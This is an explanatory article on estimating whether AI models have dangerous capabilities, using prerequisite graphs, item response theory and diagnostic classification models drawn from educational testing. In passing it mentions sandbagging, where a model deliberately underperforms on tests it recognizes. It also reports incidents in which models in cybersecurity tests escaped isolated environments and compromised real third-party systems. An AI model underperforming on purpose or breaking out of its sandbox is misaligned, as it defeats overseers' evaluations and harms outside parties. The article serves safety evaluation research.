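# Inferring hidden dangerous capabilities from prerequisite knowledge

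## What is being inferred, and why not test it directly?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into protected computer networks. AI companies run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, and several leading developers publish policies on how they will respond to the results. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the usual approach. A company names in advance a level of capability that it would consider too dangerous without extra protection, and commits to adding that protection, or to stalling further development, if a model reaches that level.

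For some skills, though, evaluators do not want to run the obvious test. To find out directly whether a model can give working instructions for a weapon, someone would have to ask for the instructions and check that they work.

A less direct route is to estimate the skill from safer ones. Long division requires subtraction, so a teacher who knows that a pupil cannot subtract can conclude, without testing it, that the pupil cannot do long division. In AI evaluation, the *target skill* is the hazardous skill whose mastery an evaluator wants to estimate without testing it directly, and a *proxy item* is a safer question or task whose result is evidence about that mastery. Educational testing offers two tools for this kind of reasoning. A prerequisite graph is a diagram of which skills depend on which others. A diagnostic classification model is a statistical model that estimates, from right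 and wrong answers, which skills a test-taker has mastered.

Evaluators already rely on proxies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as one that measures performance on proxy tasks and treats it as evidence of how close the model is to a threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a current model, reports the model's score on the chemistry part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. It warns that the benchmark does not directly test the ability to develop or use a chemical weapon, and leaves readers to infer that ability from the score.

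### Capability and score

Evaluators can't observe a model's capabilities directly, so they infer them from its answers. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes this as the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. AI evaluators often have a score without understanding how a model's capabilities produce it.

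The inference can err in either direction, but when the capability is dangerous, the worrying errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is. One cause is poor elicitation, a failure to draw out the model's best performance. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) think that a strong elicitation effort should include good supporting software, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and, where possible, extra training on worked examples. They add that elicitation techniques improve quickly, which makes it hard to set rules for how much effort is enough.

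Refusal is another cause, and its effect can be large. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared four models of the time on WMDP's chemistry material. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o reached similar accuracy, between 70 and 75 percent, but in an open-ended version o1 complied with only 10 to 15 percent of dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with 50 percent. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure would have wrongly concluded that the two models differed greatly in knowledge. The models hardly ever refused the multiple-choice version. This is an advantage of proxy items, because a bland question is unlikely to trigger a safety filter. Such questions offer less protection against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, if the model can recognize their purpose.

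### The case against asking directly

A thorough test of a hazardous skill shows readers what they would need to learn, and its answer key can teach them. In open-ended tests, a correct answer is itself dangerous material that someone has to store and grade. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite ethical and security concerns of this kind as the reason to use proxy tasks. Keeping a test private reduces the exposure but makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across commercial models, share item-level scores but keep the dual-use prompts and replies under controlled access. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system may also be sensitive to share,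 and it calls for research into efficient ways of inferring capabilities that are rare or suppressed.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design, so an ordinary testing company cannot simply write an exam on the subject. Restrictions could also extend to prerequisite knowledge. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that government AI safety institutes protect information about the capabilities that lead up to dangerous ones, by classifying it if necessary.

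Live tests can also do damage. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the OpenAI incident and argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that after such containment failures they should not try to.

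These reasons are weaker for cybersecurity, where a test can use invented targets inside a properly sealed network and come fairly close to the real skill. When such a direct test is possible, using a proxy instead loses some information. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, said in an early-2025 call for proposals that it generally prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. For example, it would rather fund a test of offensive hacking than one of coding proficiency. The argument for proxies is strongest for weapons knowledge, where no direct test is harmless.

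### From easy questions to hard ones

Item response theory is the standard way for testers to connect performance on one question with performance on another. It is a family of models that place test-takers and questions on a common scale of ability and difficulty. In the version with two parameters for each question, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

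Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination a measures how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose a subtraction problem has difficulty −1, a long-division problem has difficulty 1, and a is 1.5 for both. A pupil of ability 0 solves the subtraction problem with probability σ(1.5), about 82 percent, and the division problem with probability σ(−1.5), about 18 percent. A pupil of ability 2 has about an 82 percent chance on the division problem. So a teacher who has estimated a pupil's ability θ from subtraction problems can predict the pupil's chance of solving a division problem the pupil has never seen.

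The formula requires a value for b, the question's difficulty, but does not supply one. Testers usually estimate b from how often test-takers answer the question correctly, so somebody must already have given the division problem to a group of pupils. If nobody has ever asked a particular hazardous question, its difficulty is unknown. An evaluator can guess it from expert opinion, or measure it once on a few models under tight security and reuse the figure.

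A single ability score also gives only a test-taker's overall level. Diagnostic models replace it with a list of separate skills, each mastered or not. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, uses the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. Unlike the ability score, the list can show which of the two skills a weak pupil lacks.

### Ruling out and ruling in

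Evidence from prerequisites can support two kinds of inference. *Ruling out* means taking failure on a necessary prerequisite as evidence that the target skill is absent. *Ruling in* means taking mastery of the prerequisites as evidence that the skill is present, which is a much weaker inference.

Take 100 pupils, of whom 80 can subtract and 40 can do long division. All 40 are among the 80. A pupil picked at random has a 40 percent chance of being able to divide. If the teacher learns that the pupil cannot subtract, the chance falls to zero; if the pupil can subtract, it rises only to 50 percent. In general, when a target skill T requires a prerequisite A,

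P(T | A) = P(T) / P(A),

so a prerequisite that almost every test-taker has mastered adds almost nothing. This matters for AI because stronger models fail fewer prerequisites. The better models get, the less often an evaluator has the strong inference to use.

Test results are an imperfect measure of who can subtract. Suppose pupils who can subtract still fail a given problem one time in ten, and pupils who cannot subtract get it right one time in five. Of the 100 pupils, 24 fail: 16 who cannot subtract and 8 who can. If careless mistakes fall evenly among the pupils who can subtract, 4 of those 8 can do long division. A failed problem then lowers the chance that a pupil can do long division to 4 in 24, about 17 percent, but not to zero. Failing more problems would lower it further if the mistakes are independent. But a refusal or a deliberate wrong answer can repeat on every problem, and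 then a longer test makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Ruling out a dangerous capability this way also works only if the prerequisite is necessary. Pistillo calls such prerequisites "but for" skills, without which an action is impossible. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, applies the same condition to proxy tasks. Under its standard, the tasks are adequate if a model's failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk in question is of no concern.

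In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think it may be possible to show that a harmful result requires the proxy skill when people misuse AI, provided that the evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify this assumption for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might reach the result by a route no human would take and never need the proxy skill. School arithmetic hides this problem because a teacher knows that a pupil with a calculator can divide without subtracting, and knows to take the calculator away.

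Ruling a capability in fails for a different reason. Someone can have many of the prerequisites and still be unable to do the whole task. CSIS describes two studies of people working with AI help. In one, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Both studies measured people, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model can do, but a list of mastered prerequisites can miss the same kind of gap between writing a protocol and finishing the work.

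Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a proxy should be used only if it predicts results on similar but distinct tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. A proxy could meet that threshold and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation in the outcome unexplained. That might be enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is weak evidence that a particular model has a particular dangerous skill.

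### Whether anyone has tried the full method

The full method would fit a diagnostic classification model, together with a prerequisite graph, to a language model's answers and use the result to estimate a hazardous skill. A short search of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published study that does this, though companies may do such work without publishing it. For now, the method can be judged only by its parts, which researchers have mostly tried separately and on harmless material.

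*SkillEval* (2026) fits diagnostic models to language models' answers on five English-language benchmarks. It also draws a graph linking skills that models tend to master together, but the paper cautions that these links are not established prerequisites. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a diagnostic model to mathematics questions. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) takes actual prerequisites from New York State's school standards and examines whether language models' knowledge is coherent given those prerequisites. The work closest to safety testing, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), applies item response theory, which is simpler than a diagnostic model, to eight safety benchmarks.

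FUSE comes closest to making the full inference. Jin and colleagues gave twelve commercial models 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry. They estimated one ability for each subject, using a version of the formula above that fixes a at 1 and allows for a 25 percent chance of a lucky guess. Only 304 of the questions deal specifically with hazards, and the other 3,469 cover what the researchers call prerequisite science. Scoring the models on the 304 alone barely changed their ranking, which had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking on the full set, where 1 would mean the same order. Accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower on average.

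That is encouraging, but less so than the 0.93 makes it seem. The twelve models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable science test would put such different models in roughly the same order. Among the strongest models, which safety decisions are most likely to concern, GPT-5.5 led on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazard questions, by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the 304 questions are chemistry, so we can learn little about biology from the comparison. FUSE has no table of the skills each question requires and no prerequisite graph. It also counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks a reply lowers the model's estimated knowledge.

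Other researchers have approached the same inference through risk assessment. Balesni and colleagues describe most dangerous-capability testing as drawing a graph of the relevant capabilities, choosing and running tasks that measure them, and combining the results into a probability that the model has the capability of concern. They add that evaluators usually leave the graph implicit and assign no explicit probabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) carries out a version of the last step, combining success rates on sub-tasks into an estimate of a larger capability. ADeLe, a method described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform*, profiles a model's broad capabilities to predict its results on unseen tasks.

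Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) come closest to modeling real-world harm in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They link benchmark scores to the steps of a cyberattack in nine risk models, each a network of probabilities, but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated the links in those networks by judgment, whereas a diagnostic model would estimate them from test answers.

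## How does a prerequisite graph limit what a learner can know?

In a prerequisite graph, an arrow runs from each skill to every skill that requires it, so the graph limits which combinations of skills a learner can have. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced knowledge space theory, the mathematics of such limits, in 1985. They thought that a single test score describes a student too coarsely. Their later survey, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015), gives an algebra example with 37 types of problem, in which 217 different knowledge states (possible combinations of mastered types) contain exactly 25 types. A conventional test would presumably give students in all 217 states the same score, although they know different things.

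### The closure rule

The theory starts from a set of skills, Q. A learner's knowledge state, K, is the subset of Q that the learner has mastered. The prerequisites form a partial order on Q, written q ≤ r when q is a prerequisite of r. The order is transitive, so a prerequisite of a prerequisite is itself a prerequisite. It also has no loops: two different skills can't each require the other. The graph then limits the possible states through one rule, called closure:

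if r is in K and q ≤ r, then q is in K.

Suppose multiplication (M) requires addition (A), and long division (D) requires both subtraction (S) and multiplication. Long division then also requires addition, by transitivity. These four skills have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, nine of which violate closure because they contain a skill without all of its prerequisites.

| Skills mastered | Possible states | Struck out |
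|---|---|---|
| 0 | { } | |
| 1 | {A}, {S} | {M}, {D} |
| 2 | {A, S}, {A, M} | {A, D}, {S, M}, {S, D}, {M, D} |
| 3 | {A, S, M} | {A, S, D}, {A, M, D}, {S, M, D} |
| 4 | {A, S, M, D} | |

Suppose that pupils never make careless mistakes and never guess. If a pupil fails a multiplication problem, the teacher can rule out the three states containing M, which leaves { }, {A}, {S} and {A, S}. None of these contains D, so the teacher knows without asking that the pupil can't do long division. If the pupil solves the problem, the three states with M remain, and all of them contain addition. The teacher can then ask a subtraction problem. If the pupil fails it, the state must be {A, M}. If the pupil solves it, {A, S, M} and {A, S, M, D} remain.

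Only a long-division problem can distinguish those last two states. If long division stood for a target skill that nobody is allowed to test, the teacher couldn't tell which of the two states the learner was in.

In larger domains, closure removes a far bigger share of the subsets. Doignon and Falmagne's 37 problem types have about 137 billion subsets, of which only 4,615 are knowledge states.

### When there is more than one route

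An arrow diagram can show that a skill requires both of two others, but not that it requires either one. In an algebra example from Doignon and Falmagne, students can learn to graph a line from its equation by two routes. Both routes include plotting points, adding integers, multiplying decimals by whole numbers and finding equivalent fractions. One route also includes graphing integer functions, while the other instead includes multiplying binomials and simplifying quotients with exponents.

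For such cases they replace the arrows with a surmise system, which lists the alternative sets of prerequisites for each skill. A student who can't graph integer functions may still be able to graph a line, but a student who can't plot points won't be able to, because both routes require it. So a failure rules out the target skill only if the failed skill is on every route, including any that whoever drew the graph missed. Barnett and Thiergart's doubt about AI systems acting on their own concerns whether this condition holds.

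### Careless errors and lucky guesses

The standard way to allow for slips (careless errors) and lucky guesses is the *basic local independence model*. It gives every state K a starting probability p(K), and every question q two error rates: β for a careless error by someone who has mastered it, and η for a lucky guess by someone who has not. If R is the set of questions that a learner answers correctly, the probability of that pattern in state K is

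P(R | K) = ∏ β_q × ∏ (1 − β_q) × ∏ η_q × ∏ (1 − η_q).

The four products run over the questions the learner has mastered but got wrong, mastered and got right, not mastered but got right, and not mastered and got wrong. Multiplying them assumes "local independence", meaning that once the state is fixed, a slip on one question doesn't make a slip on another more likely. Bayes' rule then updates the starting probabilities by multiplying each p(K) by P(R | K) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Diagnostic classification models use similar error rates.

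Return to the seven arithmetic states, and let each start with probability 1/7, with a slip rate of 10 percent and a guess rate of 20 percent. A pupil fails one multiplication problem. That result has probability 0.1 in the three states that contain M and 0.8 in the other four, so the probability that the pupil can do long division is

0.1 / (3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.029.

It has fallen from 14 percent to about 3 percent, and a second failed multiplication problem would bring it to 0.4 percent.

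One correct answer each in addition, subtraction and multiplication raises the probability that a learner knows long division from 14 to 39 percent. More correct answers on those skills can raise it toward 50 percent but not above it. A learner who knows only those three skills, {A, S, M}, is as likely to answer questions on them correctly as one who also knows long division, {A, S, M, D}, so the answers can't change the relative probability of the two states. The limit is 50 percent only because the two states were assumed to be equally common.

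### How ALEKS assesses a student

ALEKS (Assessment and Learning in Knowledge Spaces) is a commercial tutoring system built on knowledge space theory, with four to five million users a year around 2020. Uzun, Doble and two colleagues at the company describe the system in *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021). Its college placement test covers 314 types of problem, and the prerequisites among them cut the number of possible knowledge states from about 10⁹⁴ to about 10²³.

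ALEKS starts with a probability for each state, based on past students. It picks a problem type that the student has roughly a 50 percent chance of having mastered, since either answer will eliminate about half of the probability. After the answer, it updates the probabilities and picks again. There are too many states to list, so ALEKS divides the problem types into smaller groups and passes information between them. Even perfect halving could take 77 questions to isolate one state out of 10²³. ALEKS stops at 29 questions and sorts the problem types into mastered (usually a probability above 80 percent), not mastered (below 20 percent) and uncertain.

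A right answer counts for more than a wrong one, because careless errors are common. Before rescaling, a right answer multiplies the probability of the states containing that problem type by about 35, while a wrong answer multiplies the probability of the other states by only about 5. Clicking "I don't know" multiplies the probability of those other states by about 50. If the student starts with an even chance of having mastered the problem type, that chance becomes about 97 percent after a right answer, 17 percent after a wrong answer and 2 percent after "I don't know".

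Right answers carry this much weight only when lucky guesses are rare, as they are in ALEKS, where most questions require students to write out an answer. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple choice, arguing that lucky guesses would make an assessment practically useless. With four options and a slip rate of 10 percent, a right answer multiplies the odds that the student has mastered the item by 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 instead of 35. This is a drawback for AI evaluation because the WMDP and FUSE questions are multiple choice.

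### How well it predicts unasked questions

To check its predictions, ALEKS adds one randomly chosen problem to each assessment and ignores the answer when it estimates the student's state. Uzun and Doble report the results for almost 2.8 million placement tests. Students correctly answered 83.8 percent of the extra problems that the system had classed as mastered, 10.2 percent of those it had classed as not mastered, and 44.9 percent of those it had classed as uncertain, which were about a sixth of the total. Predictions based on the estimated probability of a correct answer were right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for always predicting a correct answer. The predictions hardly improved after the tenth question.

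A newer placement test for schools does about as well, using at most 16 questions to cover up to 501 topics. *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues) analyzed 116,276 assessments from 2022 to early 2024. Students answered correctly on 83.4 percent of the "known" topics and 8.4 percent of the "unknown" ones. Both tests have an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

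Part of that figure reflects the system's information about which topics are hard for everybody. When Matayoshi and colleagues compared students on one topic at a time, the average AUROC was 0.84, which is still good. The same problem affects an older comparison that Doignon and Falmagne cite in the theory's favor. ALEKS predictions correlated at 0.67 with students' answers, while on a standard California algebra test the average correlation between one question and the total score was 0.36. But the ALEKS figure pools many problems of different difficulty and adjusts for careless errors, and the California figure does neither. In an earlier analysis of the same ALEKS data that didn't adjust for careless errors, pooling raised the typical correlation from 0.43 to 0.58.

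ALEKS staff carried out the 2021 and 2024 evaluations, and the newer test gets its probabilities from a neural network, so its accuracy is not evidence for the graph alone. The hazardous case also differs greatly from ALEKS, where an "unasked" question is one that this student has not seen. The system has learned from thousands of other students' answers to it, which is impossible with a question that nobody asks.

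Predictions were also weakest near the edge of what a student knows. Uzun and Doble looked at problem types that ALEKS had classed as not mastered, leaving out the uncertain ones. Students answered almost none of these correctly when they lacked many layers of prerequisites, but about 27 percent correctly when they had mastered every prerequisite. The basic local independence model does not predict this increase, because it gives each question a single guess rate regardless of what else the student knows. Errors in the graph or in the classifications may explain some of the increase. Still, if an AI model had mastered every prerequisite of a hazardous skill, classifying that skill as "not mastered" would be the kind of prediction that was least reliable here.

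### Where the graph comes from

Prerequisite graphs traditionally come from experts. In a procedure called QUERY, teachers judge whether a student who has just failed certain problems would almost certainly fail another. For m problem types there are m(2^(m−1) − 1) such questions, which is 28 for four types and 5,110 for ten, but many can be answered from earlier responses. If failing addition means failing multiplication, and failing multiplication means failing long division, then teachers don't need to be asked whether failing addition means failing long division.

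According to Doignon and Falmagne, teachers can reliably judge what failing one problem implies about another, but are less reliable about combinations of failed problems. The builders of ALEKS therefore used student data for the combinations. They estimated how often students who fail two given problems also fail a third. If the frequency was above a chosen threshold, they assumed that failing the two implies failing the third. In subjects with several hundred problem types, this removed 99 percent of the false states that the teachers' answers had left in.

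Language models are the newest source of prerequisite data. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) gave 13 models the names and descriptions of 3,196 skills from ESCO, the European Union's catalog of occupational skills, asked for the prerequisites of each, and compared the replies with lists from the catalog. The models scored from 0.811 to 0.835 on BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring highest. They scored from 0.60 to 0.71 on a second measure, which compares each list as a whole.

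Le and Abel conclude that the best models agree closely with the experts. The scores only weakly support this, because they measure similarity of wording and meaning, not how many links are correct. The paper gives no score for an unrelated list, so it is hard to tell how good 0.835 is. The reference list is also not a set of strict prerequisites. ESCO records which skills are essential for others, and a skill can be essential to doing a job well without being necessary for doing it at all. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better, but the measure would have the same faults.

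Adding a false arrow to a prerequisite graph is a worse mistake than omitting a real one. If a real arrow is missing, the graph allows some states that never occur, and the assessment needs more questions. In the arithmetic example, a false arrow from subtraction to multiplication would exclude the state {A, M}, so any pupil who multiplies well but can't subtract would look unable to multiply. In a safety test, the same mistake would make a dangerous model look safe.

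Prerequisite graphs have become cheap to produce but not to check. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) used a team of language-model agents to turn official school curricula into a graph of concepts, at a cost of $1.19 per chapter in model fees. The software checks its lists of concepts and skills against a set of rules and against textbooks, but it does not check the prerequisite links this way.

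### Logical and customary prerequisites

Some arrows reflect what a task consists of, and others reflect only the order in which schools teach. Every step of standard written long division includes a subtraction, so subtraction is a *logical* prerequisite for anyone who uses that method. Pupils usually learn the two times table before the seven times table, but the second doesn't depend on the first. That order is *customary*, and a learner with a different history need not follow it.

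Pupils' answers can't show which type an arrow is. If every school teaches the two times table first, nearly everyone who fails it will also fail the seven times table, and a method that looks for such patterns will draw an arrow between them. *Learning Sequences* (2008), a paper on the algorithms behind ALEKS, predicts that students in different countries will have different typical knowledge states because their school systems differ. A language model differs from the original pupils even more than a foreign student does, because it learns from a large collection of text without following a school timetable. Arrows inferred from human answers should therefore count for little when assessing a model until someone has shown that the task itself requires them.

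*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* argues that the prerequisites of mathematics pass this test because mathematical procedures belong to mathematics itself and not to human psychology. The paper gives the example of a model that fails 3 + 3 but solves 3 × 3, and argues that such a model has probably memorized the product or matched a pattern instead of reasoning.

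A model that has memorized 3 × 3 may not be reasoning, but it still answers correctly. Addition is a logical prerequisite for working out the product by repeated addition, but a model can produce the number 9 without it. Similarly, long division requires subtraction, but a pupil can instead find 84 ÷ 7 by trying multiples of 7 until one equals 84. Whether an arrow is logical therefore depends on whether its target is a method or a result. A teacher may care about the method, but with a hazardous skill the result causes the harm, so a memorized answer can be as dangerous as one the model worked out.

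## How do diagnostic classification models turn answers into estimates of mastery?

ALEKS estimates which types of problem a student has mastered, while a diagnostic classification model estimates which underlying skills the student has mastered. One problem can require several skills. To use the model, testers have to specify which skills each problem requires and how those skills combine to produce a right answer.

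### Attributes, profiles and the Q-matrix

Each skill in the model is called an *attribute* and is usually coded as either mastered (1) or not mastered (0). With K attributes, a test-taker's *mastery profile* is a list of K values, each 0 or 1, written α = (α₁, …, α_K). It is another way to write a knowledge state. If the attributes are addition, subtraction and multiplication, a pupil with the profile (1, 1, 0) can add and subtract but can't multiply.

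The *Q-matrix*, which Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced in the early 1980s, records which attributes each problem requires. It has a row for every problem and a column for every attribute.

| Problem | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 − 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 × 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × 6 + 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Experts usually fill in the matrix by working through each problem. In *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000) do this for 2½ + 4²⁄₄. They convert both numbers to improper fractions, rewrite the sum as 10/4 + 18/4, add to get 28/4 and divide to get 7. They list four attributes: adding integers, multiplying integers, converting mixed numbers and dividing integers.

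A pupil could also add 2 and 4, notice that the two halves make 1, and reach 7 without converting anything. The row in the Q-matrix is wrong for that pupil, so Gierl and his co-authors expect a pupil with all four attributes to solve such problems only if the pupil uses the approach that row assumes.

### When a problem requires every listed skill

The best-known diagnostic model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It first works out whether the test-taker has every skill that the problem requires:

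η = ∏ α_k^(q_k).

The product runs over all K attributes, and q_k is the problem's entry for attribute k in the Q-matrix. If the problem doesn't require an attribute, q_k is 0 and the factor equals 1 whatever the test-taker knows (0⁰ counts as 1 here). If the problem does require it, the factor is α_k. So η is 1 for a test-taker who has all the required attributes and 0 for anyone who lacks one or more.

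The chance of a right answer then depends on the problem's slip rate s and guess rate g:

P(correct) = 1 − s if η = 1, and g if η = 0.

Suppose the problem 2 × 6 + 5 has a slip rate of 10 percent and a guess rate of 20 percent. A pupil who can add and multiply but not subtract has η = 1¹ × 0⁰ × 1¹ = 1, and a 90 percent chance of solving it. A pupil who can add and subtract but not multiply has η = 1¹ × 1⁰ × 0¹ = 0, and a 20 percent chance. A pupil with none of the three skills also has a 20 percent chance, because in DINA having only some of the required skills doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer.

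The names "slip" and "guess" can mislead. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, warn that real slipping and guessing may be the least important reasons why answers differ from η. Answers may also differ because a problem is badly worded, the Q-matrix is incomplete, or test-takers use a different method. If many people without the listed skills solve a problem, the model estimates a high guess rate, even if they used a reliable method that the experts overlooked.

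### When some of the skills are enough

Some problems offer a choice of methods. A pupil can find 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 by adding the sevens or by multiplying 7 by 4. DINO, the "or" counterpart of DINA, covers this case by changing the definition of η:

η = 1 − ∏ (1 − α_k)^(q_k).

Now η is 1 if the test-taker has at least one of the listed skills, and the slip and guess rates work as before. Researchers often use this rule in psychiatry, where the attributes are mental disorders (Gu and Xu, 2019, *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*). In education, it can overestimate what people know (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis*).

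Many problems fit neither rule, because having part of the required knowledge helps somewhat. De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, introduced a model, G-DINA, that allows for this. For a problem that lists two skills,

P(correct) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂.

Here δ₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, δ₁ and δ₂ are what each skill adds by itself, and δ₁₂ is an extra amount for having both. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to zero gives DINA. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to the same value and δ₁₂ to minus that value gives DINO. The table compares the three models for a problem that lists addition and multiplication. The G-DINA column is an example with δ₀ = 0.2, δ₁ = 0.1, δ₂ = 0.2 and δ₁₂ = 0.4.

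| Skills mastered | DINA | DINO | G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Addition only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Multiplication only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The log-linear model, which Henson, Templin and Willse (2008), in *Defining a Family of Cognitive Diagnosis Models Using Log-Linear Models*, used to relate the common models to one another, has the same terms but adds them up on the scale of log-odds:

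log(P / (1 − P)) = λ₀ + λ₁α₁ + λ₂α₂ + λ₁₂α₁α₂.

De la Torre showed that the log-linear model and G-DINA are equivalent when all their terms are included. For example, two skills divide test-takers into four groups, and each formula has four adjustable numbers, enough to match each group's success rate.

Researchers now often choose a general model when they doubt that a test follows the "and" rule. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, uses G-DINA for this reason. But a general model needs many more test-takers because it has more quantities to estimate. For a problem that requires five skills, a full general model has 32 quantities to estimate, while DINA has two.

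### Deleting the profiles that prerequisites forbid

If addition is a prerequisite of multiplication, nobody belongs in the "multiplication only" row of the table above. Hierarchical models apply the closure rule by deleting such rows. In the log-linear model, the separate term for multiplication disappears along with the row, leaving

log(P / (1 − P)) = λ₀ + λ₁α₁ + λ₁₂α₁α₂,

where α₁ is addition and α₂ is multiplication.

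A prerequisite arrow is stricter than an arrow in a Bayesian network, the usual diagram for linked probabilities. In a Bayesian network, an arrow from addition to multiplication could mean only that pupils who can't add probably can't multiply.

Tatsuoka's *rule space* was an early way to combine prerequisites with test answers. With k unrelated attributes, or skills, a test could contain 2^k − 1 types of problem, one for every combination of required skills, so ten attributes give 1,023 types. Prerequisites reduce this number. If addition is a prerequisite for multiplication, testers drop the type that requires multiplication alone, which leaves problems that require only addition and problems that require both. A pupil who never slips or guesses will fail both types, solve only the addition problem, or solve both. Tatsuoka compared each pupil's real answers with these ideal patterns, using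 the pupil's estimated ability and a measure of how unusual the answers were.

The attribute hierarchy method developed from rule space. Gierl, Wang and Zhou (2008), in *Using the Attribute Hierarchy Method to Make Diagnostic Inferences*, applied it to algebra questions from the March 2005 SAT, an American college admissions test. Specialists listed the skills and put them in order. The researchers checked the specialists' work by having students think aloud while solving the questions, then compared the ideal patterns with the answers of 5,000 test-takers.

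For this comparison they used an index that checks, for each problem a test-taker solved, whether the same person also solved the other problems that require the same skills or only some of them. The index runs from 1, when the answers fully agree with the hierarchy, to −1, when every check fails. A pupil who solves one multiplication problem but fails two addition problems scores −1. The researchers took values above 0.70 as a sign of good fit.

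To estimate each person's skills, the researchers trained a small neural network on the ideal patterns and the skills that went with them. The network turns any set of answers into a number between 0 and 1 for each skill. But all of its training patterns come from the researchers' own hierarchy. Wang and colleagues note that, in this approach generally, flaws in the model that generates the training patterns carry over into the network.

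### Testing the hierarchy itself

In *Hierarchical Diagnostic Classification Models*, Templin and Bradshaw (2013) made the hierarchy a testable hypothesis. They fit the log-linear model once with all profiles and once with only those the hierarchy permits, then tested whether removing the others made the fit significantly worse.

The idea for the hierarchical model came from an English proficiency exam. The exam tested three attributes, which give eight possible profiles, but the full model placed few if any test-takers in four of them, as if people mastered the skills in a fixed order. The hierarchical model fit the exam data better than the full model.

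The statisticians von Davier and Haberman objected that if skills form a single chain, the number of skills someone has mastered already determines which ones they are, so a simpler model with one scale would be enough. Templin and Bradshaw replied in *The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models* (2014). They conceded that a one-scale model fit the English exam best, but pointed out that the exam's makers had originally calibrated it with such a model. Test makers often discard questions that don't fit a single scale, which would make the data look one-dimensional. They also gave the example of addition, multiplication and exponents, where the permitted profiles are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Three skills can form six chains, and the number of skills mastered doesn't show which chain is correct.

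The critics are right that once the order is known, the count gives the profile, but Templin and Bradshaw's test is still useful for checking whether the assumed order is correct. The test needs answers to problems on every skill in the chain. If nobody tests the last skill, the answers can't show whether it depends on the skill before it.

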